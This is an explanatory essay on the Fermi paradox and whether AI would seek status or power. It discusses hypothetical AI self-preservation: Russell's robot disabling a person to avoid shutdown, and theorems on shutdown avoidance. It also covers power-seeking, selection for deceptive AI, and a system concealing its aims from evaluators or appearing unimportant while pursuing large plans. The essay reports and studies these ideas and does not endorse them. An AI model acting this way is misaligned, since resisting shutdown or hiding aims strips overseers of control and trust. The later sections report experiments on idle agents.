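# Whether AI would compete with humans for status, and whether AI civilisations explain the Fermi paradox

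## Fermi's question, and why ambition matters to it

The Fermi paradox is that civilisations have had many chances to arise and spread in the universe, yet we see no sign of one. Scientists have proposed many explanations, and some recent ones involve artificial intelligence (AI). If civilisations tend to hand their affairs over to machines, or to die out and leave machines behind, then what we see in the sky depends on what those machines want. Machines content with what they have might stay at home for billions of years without giving any sign we could detect. Ambitious machines should have reached the Solar System long ago, or at least have visibly changed some star or galaxy.

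The same uncertainty about motives underlies a debate over whether AI systems would compete with people for rank and influence or would lack drive and do little. If they would be idle and contented, they would pose little threat to human status, and their idleness could also help explain why we have seen no sign of other civilisations. But anyone who expects AI systems to strive for power has to explain why no other civilisation's machines have turned up.

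### The question and its name

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. For *Where Is Everybody?*, Jones collected letters from the three men who had lunch with Fermi at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, probably in the summer of 1950. They were Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the walk to lunch, the group had talked about flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men carried off New York's missing rubbish bins. At the table, in the middle of a conversation about something else, Fermi asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

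York remembered more than the other two. In his account, Fermi estimated the probability of Earth-like planets, of life on such a planet, and of humans given life, as well as the likely duration of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York also recalled three suggested reasons why they had not. Interstellar flight might be impossible, technological civilisations might not last long enough, or those able to travel might always judge the trip not worth the effort. He warned that his memory of these last remarks was hazy. The third reason explains the lack of visitors by motive, and the word "always" has been a difficulty for it ever since, because the same judgement must hold for every civilisation able to make the trip.

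It is doubtful that Fermi saw any paradox. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, read the letters as showing that Fermi questioned interstellar travel but never the existence of extraterrestrials. He traced the phrase "Fermi paradox" to 1977, two years after the astronomer Michael Hart published the argument it now usually refers to. Gray also objected that the argument assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among their worlds and that they would persist for millions or billions of years, any of which could be false.

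Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replied that the history of a name has no bearing on the problem. He preferred a broader statement, the "Great Silence", according to which the lack of any detectable activities or traces of other civilisations is incompatible with there being many of them, given the usual assumptions about what they could do. This version covers any technosignature, an observable trace of technology such as a radio signal, an artefact or waste heat. Ćirković thought the puzzle had become worse with time, citing a calculation that Earth-like planets in the Galaxy have a median age of 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years, so that a typical one has had nearly 2 billion years longer than Earth to produce a civilisation.

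Gray is right that the failure of radio searches proves little, because they have covered a small share of the spectrum and usually watch a given spot for only minutes. But the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth is a much firmer observation, and Hart based his argument on it.

### Hart's colonists and Tipler's machines

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He argued that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, some would have achieved space travel and colonised it, as humans colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. He then tried to rule out other explanations, which he grouped as physical, sociological, temporal, and the idea that visitors came but did not stay.

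He countered the physical explanations by pointing out that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Sirius, one of the nearest stars, in 88 years. Travellers could sleep through the voyage or raise their successors on board. A fusion-powered ship would need to carry about nine times its own weight in fuel at departure, which he considered modest.

Later writers repeat the numbers in Hart's temporal argument. Hart supposed that a civilisation sends ships to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and that each colony later does the same. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier moves outward at a tenth of light speed and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If the pauses are as long as the voyages, the crossing takes roughly twice as long. Hart rounded up and concluded that other civilisations would have had time to reach Earth unless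 they had set out less than 2 million years ago. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so a late start could explain their absence only if the first two spacefaring species arose within about 2 million years of each other, a five-thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

These figures depend on colonists continuing to expand. William Newman and Carl Sagan modelled colonisation as a slow diffusion and found that a civilisation with zero population growth might need 10 billion years. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), Wright, Mullan and colleagues disputed that calculation and put the maximum at under a billion years, which is still much shorter than the Galaxy's history.

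In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. Gray quotes his estimate that such a probe, with roughly human-level intelligence and the rockets of the day, could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. The idea was powerful because the probes would cost their senders little. In a passage reproduced on Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, Tipler writes that the senders pay only for the first few probes, enough to be sure that one copies itself in another system, and the rest follow at no further expense.

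Sagan and Newman answered that uncontrolled replicators would endanger everyone and that a sensible civilisation might refuse to build them. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, accepts the danger but doubts that expansion needs unlimited copying. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light-years, so a civilisation launching one probe a year could send one to each in 10,000 years. By his estimate, a 10-kilogram probe at one per cent of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which is very little for a civilisation with industry in space. On this estimate energy is no obstacle, but reliability remains an open question because nobody has built a machine that survives a 10,000-year flight.

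Hart's argument requires colonists to want to move on at every stop. In Tipler's version, one group of builders need only decide once to launch self-replicating probes, which can then spread by following their instructions, without any ambition of their own.

### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used the silence to ask about humanity's future. He listed the steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple single cells, complex single cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and finally an explosion of colonisation. Nothing around any of the billion trillion stars in view appears to have completed every step, so at least one must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is whatever makes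 it so unlikely that lifeless matter leads to a visible, expanding civilisation.

A series of hurdles could explain the silence without any single disaster. Hanson suggested about nine hard biological steps, plus the need to have the right kind of planet and to survive the present era. If, on average, one candidate in a hundred passed each of these eleven hurdles, only one in 10 billion trillion would pass them all, which would be few enough to account for the silence.

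Humanity's prospects depend on where the improbable steps lie. If they lie in the past, in the origin of life or of complex cells, humanity has already passed them and its future is open. If they lie ahead, something stops nearly every civilisation that reaches the human stage. Hanson therefore regarded evidence of extraterrestrial life as bad news. Finding single-celled life that arose independently on Mars would show that the first steps are easy and that more of the filter lies in later steps, perhaps ones humanity has yet to face.

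The history of life on Earth cannot easily settle the matter, as Hanson showed with an example. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Success is very rare, but when all five locks do open in time, the third takes 0.20 hours on average and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, even though the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Similarly, observers can exist only on planets where life got through every step in time, so the time a hard step took on Earth reveals almost nothing about how hard it was.

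AI comes after humanity's present stage, so any explanation that rests on it puts part of the filter ahead of us. This need not mean extinction, because Hanson's last step is colonisation, and a civilisation of contented machines that never left home would also fail it. Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in biology.

### The Drake equation, and what it leaves out

York's chain of probabilities resembles a formula that came out of a 1961 meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, and bears the name of the radio astronomer Frank Drake. In its usual form it is

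N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

where

- N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals astronomers could detect now;
- R∗ is the average number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year;
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets;
- ne is the average number of planets, in a system that has any, that could support life;
- fl is the fraction of such planets on which life appears;
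- fi is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves;
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology with detectable signals;
- L is the average time, in years, for which they go on releasing those signals.

The first six factors on the right multiply to give the number of new detectable civilisations per year, and multiplying that rate by L gives the number detectable at any time. If one appears every century and stays detectable for 10,000 years, the Galaxy holds about 100 at any time, but if each stays detectable for only 200 years, it holds two.

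Wright and colleagues point out that L, in the Drake equation, is the time over which a civilisation communicates, although writers often treat it as the time before a civilisation destroys itself. On this definition, a society that loses interest in the outside world lowers L just as much as one that perishes, so an AI too lazy to communicate would have the same effect on L as one that killed its makers.

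The Drake equation has no factor for spreading. It treats every civilisation as staying in one place for a limited time, but a single expanding civilisation could fill the Galaxy while adding only one to the count of origins. Hart and Tipler were arguing about this omission. Motives matter here because whether a civilisation expands depends partly on whether it wants to.

### Drive, ambition and status

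"What machines want" covers several things. A drive is a lasting tendency to pursue some end without being told to. Ambition is a drive to gain more resources, influence or achievement than one has. A cat's urges to hunt and sleep are drives, but hardly ambitions. Status is rank in the eyes of others. Psychologists call it dominance when people win it by force or threat, as a playground bully does, and prestige when they win it by skill that others admire, as a great violinist does. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with other goals. Survival and resources are the standard examples, because both help with almost any project.

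Arguments about AI and human rank often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Machines would want status for its own sake**, as many people seem to. For this to be true, something in their making, such as training on human behaviour, must have put the desire there.
- **Machines would seek status as a means.** A system with a long task ahead of it may find the work easier if people obey it or trust it. This requires goals and foresight but no vanity.
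- **Machines would take status from people without wanting anything.** When a program does better the work for which others admired a person, that person's prestige can fall even though the program is indifferent to it. Competence is enough, together with people's decisions to use it.

Finding that a chatbot does not care about praise would be evidence against the claim that AI would want status for its own sake, but it would not affect the other two claims.

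Motives for expanding into space divide in the same way. Ivliev reports an argument by the astrophysicist Sergey Popov that rational machines would drop galactic expansion if its main motive was prestige or romance. Perhaps they would, but *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) lists several other motives that would each make self-replicating probes a reasonable choice: outliving one's star, watching for dangerous neighbours, and gathering knowledge. These reasons are instrumental, so an agent with no interest in glory could act on them.

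Expansion may not need a motive. Hanson observed that crabgrass colonises a lawn without having a purpose. Creatures that reproduce and spread come to outnumber those that do not, whatever they intend. The same holds for machines, provided they make copies, the copies vary and nothing stops the ones that spread. So even if most machines lacked ambition, the sky would stay silent only if they also saw no practical use in spreading and no stray line of copies escaped and multiplied.

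### The exception problem

Hart gave the example of a Contemplation Hypothesis, on which advanced civilisations devote themselves to spiritual matters and ignore space. It might explain why the inhabitants of a planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might feel differently. Even if the Vegans never changed, the hypothesis would not explain why the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius and Altair stayed at home too. It explains Fact A only if it holds for every species at every time. Wright and colleagues named the mistake of assuming such uniformity the "monocultural fallacy". The writer and physicist David Brin had made a similar point in 1983 with his principle of non-exclusiveness, that alien species will not all behave alike. The exception problem is the objection that one expanding civilisation defeats an explanation based on the restraint of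 all the others.

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations have existed and that each independently had a 1% chance of expanding. The chance that all of them stayed at home is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. An explanation that works for 99 civilisations out of 100 therefore leaves the silence almost entirely unexplained. The table gives the chance of total silence for other values.

| Chance that each civilisation expands | 10 civilisations | 1,000 civilisations | 100,000 civilisations |
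|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% | effectively zero |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |

If there are only ten civilisations, as in the left-hand column, restraint easily explains the silence. But Wright and colleagues reply that this argument concedes most of Hart's case, because intelligent life is then very rare, and its rarity, rather than restraint, explains the silence.

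Fermi's question becomes harder to answer when other galaxies are included. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping in which self-replicating probes travel between galaxies at a tenth of light speed. In the model, probes would have filled half the universe by now if only one galaxy in 240,000, or about one star in 24 quadrillion, had ever launched them. Kipping kept the model deliberately simple, with three main parameters, and it does not test whether a probe could survive the journey or keep copying itself reliably afterwards.

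The exception problem has a good reply. Multiplying 0.99 by itself 1,000 times gives the chance of silence only if the civilisations choose independently. Suppose instead that one common cause stops all of them with probability q, and that otherwise they choose independently. The chance of silence is then q + (1 − q) × 0.99^1000, which is almost exactly q. If q is 10%, silence is more than 2,000 times as likely as it was under independence, and adding more civilisations hardly changes that 10% chance. Physical explanations have this advantage from the start because they apply to every civilisation, as the impossibility of interstellar travel would.

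Every AI explanation of the Fermi paradox proposes such a common behavioural cause. The machines may learn to reward themselves and stop, lack any urge to expand (as the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest), decide that expansion isn't worthwhile, wait for a colder universe, or destroy their makers (as in Michael Garrett's version). Each explanation requires that nearly all civilisations build such machines before they send anything to the stars, and that nearly all the machines turn out alike, however different their makers were.

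"Nearly all" is a demanding standard. With 1,000 civilisations, a common influence has to cut each one's chance of expanding to about 1 in 10,000 before silence becomes likely. Hanson similarly objected that the social explanations of his day needed civilisations to give up expansion with "a very high reliability" and offered no reason to expect it. The requirement is stricter still if civilisations can change their minds. If each of the 1,000 reconsiders every 10,000 years for a million years, silence requires 100,000 refusals, and the right-hand column of the table applies. Machines may be more consistent than people, because a machine that preserved its goals exactly would never change its mind as the Vegans did. But preserving its goals would not make it agree with machines from other stars.

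Ivliev doubts that they would agree. He argues that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that AI does not remove differences in goals and may sharpen them. He puts the case for a modest programme of backup probes as an inequality, pV > c. Here p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the probes, which he considers tiny. The inequality leaves out the chance that the backups fail and the harm they might do, for instance by growing into rivals, which Hanson counted among the reasons a society might prefer to stay at home. Both would make expansion less worthwhile, perhaps by a lot. But Ivliev's argument requires only a few civilisations to find the probes worthwhile, whereas an explanation from restraint requires almost every civilisation to decide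 against them.

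## Would machines want status?

People who expect machines to lack ambition usually argue that human ambition is a product of evolution. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence helps achieve a goal but does not supply one. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built the urge to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, who were often violent, intelligence helped individuals gain dominance and so leave more offspring. Because intelligence and the wish to dominate evolved together in humans, we assume that one brings the other. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so Zador and LeCun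 saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct or an urge to dominate.

Zador and LeCun drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, whereas the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. A few species are enough to show that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. But these animals also fight over scarce things, in this case mates, and machines may have scarce things to compete for too, such as computing time.

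LeCun later wrote in a tweet that the cleverest people do not generally rule the others and are not the ones who most want to. Politicians and business leaders often have staff more intelligent than themselves, and most of the staff do not want to take the leader's place. He expected engineers to build AI to be like such staff. Humans would then remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the agenda.

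This comparison assumes that the assistant and the leader never want incompatible things. If their goals conflict, the assistant can obstruct the leader even without wanting to be in charge. A leader may also gradually hand over most decisions to a sufficiently useful assistant, and some dictators rose from such positions. LeCun did not explain how engineers would ensure that an AI had the temperament of a loyal aide.

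The evolutionary argument also overlooks that natural selection may not be the only way to acquire a desire for status, and this gap matters more now than it did in 2019. Chatbots learn from text written by people who boast, envy and compete, and they might pick up some of the same motives.

### Status as a means

Those who reply to Zador and LeCun usually grant that machines have no inborn drives. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals help with nearly any final goal, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists Bostrom's five: staying alive, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added power. Bostrom did not list status, but it can help an agent achieve some of the goals he did list.

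The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the thesis to LeCun and Zador in a Facebook exchange, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot gets the coffee 99 times in 100 without pressing and every time if it presses, and nothing in its reward counts against pressing. Russell stressed that he had not given the robot any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

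LeCun's main answer was that designers would penalise pressing the button. In the example, a penalty worth more than a hundredth of a cup of coffee would stop the robot. He added that the robot loses its reason for self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee, and that people could change an objective that led to bad behaviour. Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan outside the toy example, because people retaliate. Russell replied that firms put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time. He said that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had once maximised clicks and had to stop because that was the wrong objective. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people can get the objective right, and how sure they need to be. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but Russell would not.

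LeCun argued in the debate that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives, and cited as evidence the lack of domination among solitary animals such as orangutans. A simpler explanation is that a solitary animal gains little from rank because it seldom needs anything from others of its kind. A machine that works among people needs electricity, data and permission from them, so it benefits more from their good opinion than an orangutan does from its neighbours'.

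### Counting outcomes

Russell's robot shows that one goal can make control over people useful. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a result about most goals.

For example, an agent might have to choose between two paths. The left path leads only to outcome A, while the right path leads to a junction where it can choose B, C or D. Each outcome is final. We do not know what the agent values, so we give each outcome an independent random value between 0 and 1. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that chooses well goes right with probability 3/4. It is more likely to go right because more of the outcomes it might want are there, even if it does not care about freedom or influence for their own sake.

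Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where

- s is the agent's present state;
- R(s) is the reward for being in that state;
- V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from s onwards;
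- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one step later compared with the same reward now;
- E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current position, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of n independent draws averages n/(n + 1). The junction therefore has a power of 3/4, and a position that leads only to A has a power of 1/2.

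The theorem does not require random draws. Any four different values, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. The 10 lands on A in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent should go right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, and the two sides are suitably separate, then the larger side is the best choice in at least as many rearrangements as the smaller, whatever the values.

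Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, much like A. Under most reward functions, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward therefore does better by avoiding it. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive is still usually best if we keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the score with some other reward. This is because a living player can reach thousands of situations, while a dead one can reach only the "game over" screen.

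The proof covers agents that follow the best possible policy in a world with finitely many states, all of which they can observe. "Most" means most rearrangements, counting each once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks are only partly observable, and that designers try to choose good rewards. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents planning far ahead would gather resources to the detriment of others. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the result beyond optimal agents to decision-makers that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing their settings. A major limitation for trained systems is that the result applies only insofar as they optimise the reward used in training.

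Turner's *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* criticised both sides of the Facebook exchange for overlooking probability. He thought they should have debated how likely seeking power is to be optimal, given what we believe about a machine's objective, or how likely a machine is to learn to seek power.

### From random goals to trained systems

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, but finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. One reason is that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his projects, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to stockpile resources would just delay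 the milk. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either one.

Gallow does find three biases. An agent with random desires leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. The third bias sends the agent right at the fork. Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power, though it may coincide with one in particular decisions. The bias against chance could work against a bid for high rank, since nobody can be sure how rivals will respond. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, instrumental rationality does not guarantee that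 a machine will keep the same goal over very long periods, whether that goal is conquest or staying at home.

The assumption of a random draw is doubtful for trained systems. Gallow discusses the concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might have wanted. He considers the concern fair but sets it aside. Suppose that in outcome A the agent is switched off on request, and that training has made the agent value A most. It then goes left, however many outcomes lie to the right.

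Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related objection. An agent maximises the values it has, so counting rearrangements of those values predicts its behaviour only if training could easily have given it the rearranged values instead. Thorstad also shows that the theorem can favour idleness. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among for ever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there tends to be optimal. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but it abandons the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Whether the method predicts a machine that resists shutdown or one that idles for ever therefore depends on how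 its options are mapped, and we cannot use the method to choose between striving and idle machines without knowing which map is right.

Wanting some power also doesn't mean wanting as much as possible. Thorstad observes that most people want money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point with nation-states, which can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. As evidence that trained systems have such scruples, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused when he asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research. But a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the means.

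Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He thinks the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal has at least some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, a judge and a rich landlord can each do things the other cannot, and it is not obvious which has more power.

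These criticisms don't rule out a modest version of the thesis. A machine with a long task and some foresight will often have a reason to keep useful options open. How strong that reason is, and whether other aims outweigh it, depends on the goals the machine acquired in training.

### Natural selection or breeding

Zador and LeCun assumed that AI does not undergo natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, disputed this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems differ, developers base new versions on the successful ones, and the new versions keep many of the old features. Firms and governments adopt whatever helps them beat their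 rivals, and Hendrycks expected the winning systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly constrained by morality. The process could also run much faster than biological evolution, because software generations are short.

The word "selfish" has an unusual sense in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. For example, helping people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well counts as selfish because it reduces human control, even if the system was only trying to help.

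Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness in the ordinary sense follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but breeders killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, tends to produce selfish creatures because they leave more offspring. When people choose, the result depends on what they want. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated machines could still be dangerous, because an army might want lethal machines, just as some breeders wanted fighting dogs.

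They regard AI as domesticated because humans decide which systems to develop and release. Engineers also copy ideas from rival firms and sometimes replace a whole design at once, whereas blind evolution works mostly by small changes within separate lines of descent. This leaves less opportunity for selfishness to build up unnoticed over many generations.

Hendrycks might answer that competition forces developers to accept traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, competitive industries that became safer because consumers, regulators and courts penalised danger. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the argument, Boudry (2025) adds that even hostile governments would have no use for an AI that might turn on its makers. Both comparisons have limits. Reactors fail in fairly few, well-understood ways, while AI has so many uses that regulators cannot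 list all the dangers in advance. Engineers also understand how a reactor works far better than how a large neural network does. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge these differences, but reply that animal and plant breeders managed for centuries without knowing about genes. They also mention that breeders sometimes produced dangerous results by accident, such as poisonous potatoes.

Breeders can select only for what they can observe, so a system that understood how people were judging it could behave well while concealing other aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already have selfish aims to hide them, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection creating the selfishness. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because hidden aims might come from other sources, such as instrumental reasoning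 or the imitation of people.

Both sides agree that if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection would favour systems that cling to survival and seek dominance. Boudry and Friederich add that an intelligent machine free of human control might plan its own successors, in which case selection would still not be blind. They disagree with Hendrycks mostly about whether people will keep control over which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich's best example of that control is that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 on its own, but that example becomes weaker as firms hand more of the work of building AI to AI.

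### Power without rank

Most of these arguments concern power, which an agent can have without any status. Turner and colleagues define power by an agent's options and possible goals, without reference to anyone's opinion of the agent. A robot alone on an asteroid could have great power in this sense, but it could have no status because nobody else would be there. Boudry cites Russell's "gorilla problem", the worry that superintelligent AI could leave humans as dependent on its goodwill as gorillas are on ours. Humans gained this control over gorillas without caring about their own status among them.

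Zador and LeCun's argument bears most directly on a desire for status for its own sake. It rules out natural selection as a source of that desire, and instrumental convergence doesn't supply another. Russell's robot, for example, would have no reason to seek the respect of people who could neither help nor hinder it.

A machine might still want status as a means to other goals, and the fork shows when. Suppose people let a system they trust take the right-hand path and restrict one they distrust to the left. Their trust then raises the system's power from 1/2 to 3/4, and three out of four random goals would give it a reason to earn that trust. But if the system can reach the junction without anyone's consent, by buying or stealing access, it doesn't need a good reputation. High rank may even be a handicap, since having more options than others can, as Gallow notes, cause resentment and competition.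 A machine with large plans might therefore do best to look useful and unimportant. One person's rise in rank is also another's fall, whereas Gallow sees no reason to assume that more power for a machine must mean less for humanity.

Selection by humans may weaken the traits that win rank by force (dominance) while strengthening those that win admiration (prestige). People stopped breeding from aggressive dogs, and they are likely to reject an AI that threatens its users for the same reason. But they also bred cocker spaniels for the floppy ears they found endearing, and they tend to choose AI systems that impress them. AI systems could come to win more admiration without wanting it, just as a spaniel's ears attract affection whether or not the dog wants it. Experiments could test whether systems trained to please people also come to want approval, for example by leaving an agent free to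 choose what to do.

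## What AI agents do when left without a task

A language model runs only when a program calls it, and it stops when its reply ends. To see what a model does without a task, researchers have to turn it into an agent by writing a program that calls it repeatedly and gives it tools, such as a place to store notes. The model has to write something on each call, so it can't be completely idle. Experiments can still show whether agents start projects of their own, which would suggest a drive, and whether they try to get more resources or influence, which would suggest ambition.

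### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Grok 4 from xAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the program called the model again with its earlier messages and a private note it had written to itself. The agents could store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly and only when an agent wrote first. They could not act on the outside world.

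Each agent was told, "You have no external task and can do what you want." It was also told that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and should actively choose what to explore. All 18 agents found something to do. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns: carrying out a project, experimenting on itself, and philosophising about its own nature.

| Model | Project | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
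|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The projects could be elaborate. One o3 agent began by recalling what it knew about how ants follow scent trails to food and how some algorithms copy them. It then proposed adding a "negative" scent to mark paths to avoid, wrote out an algorithm, analysed it on an example with two paths, and wrote a simulation in Python. It couldn't run the code, so in the last cycle it traced through the steps itself and found four bugs.

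A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it started by reading its notes about itself. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, to mathematical logic, chaos theory and the idea that having few cycles left might make them more meaningful. The operator's remark that he was mortal had prompted that last idea, so even his brief replies sometimes influenced what an agent did next.

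The agents were busy but not ambitious. None asked for more capabilities, tried to keep running after its session or complained about its tools. They had only a notebook and a way to contact the operator, so they could not have seized much, but they could have asked for more.

Eighteen runs are too few to rule out that agents occasionally ask for more. If they did so in 15% of runs, a set of 18 would still contain no example about one time in 20. GPT-5, o3 and Opus each behaved consistently, but over only three runs each. Szeider also kept the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, between 0 and 0.2. Low temperatures make repeated runs more alike, although Grok ran at 0 and still behaved differently each time.

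A bigger problem is that the prompt told the agents to explore, so they were following an instruction when they did. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which projects each model tends to choose than of whether it would start one without being told to.

We also can't tell from what the agents wrote about their own feelings whether they had wishes or only wrote as though they did. The Gemini agent reported a "sense of accomplishment", which might suggest that it wanted to succeed. But the models disagreed widely when Szeider had all six rate the 18 histories on a ten-point scale of conscious experience. The same history could score from 1 to 9 depending on the rater. GPT-5, o3 and Grok gave their own histories a 1, while Gemini and Sonnet gave theirs an average of 8.3.

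### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them exchange messages, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". It described the results in the model's system card, a report on its testing released alongside it in May 2025. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages.

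Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "love" appeared in 95% of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to fall into from many starting points. Anthropic said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

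Part of the explanation may be that the copies reinforced each other. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the exchange as some sort of feedback loop. If each reply used 10% more words of gratitude than the message before it, the 30th reply would contain about 17 times as many as the first message. A mild tendency to be agreeable could therefore build into rapture without that being either copy's goal.

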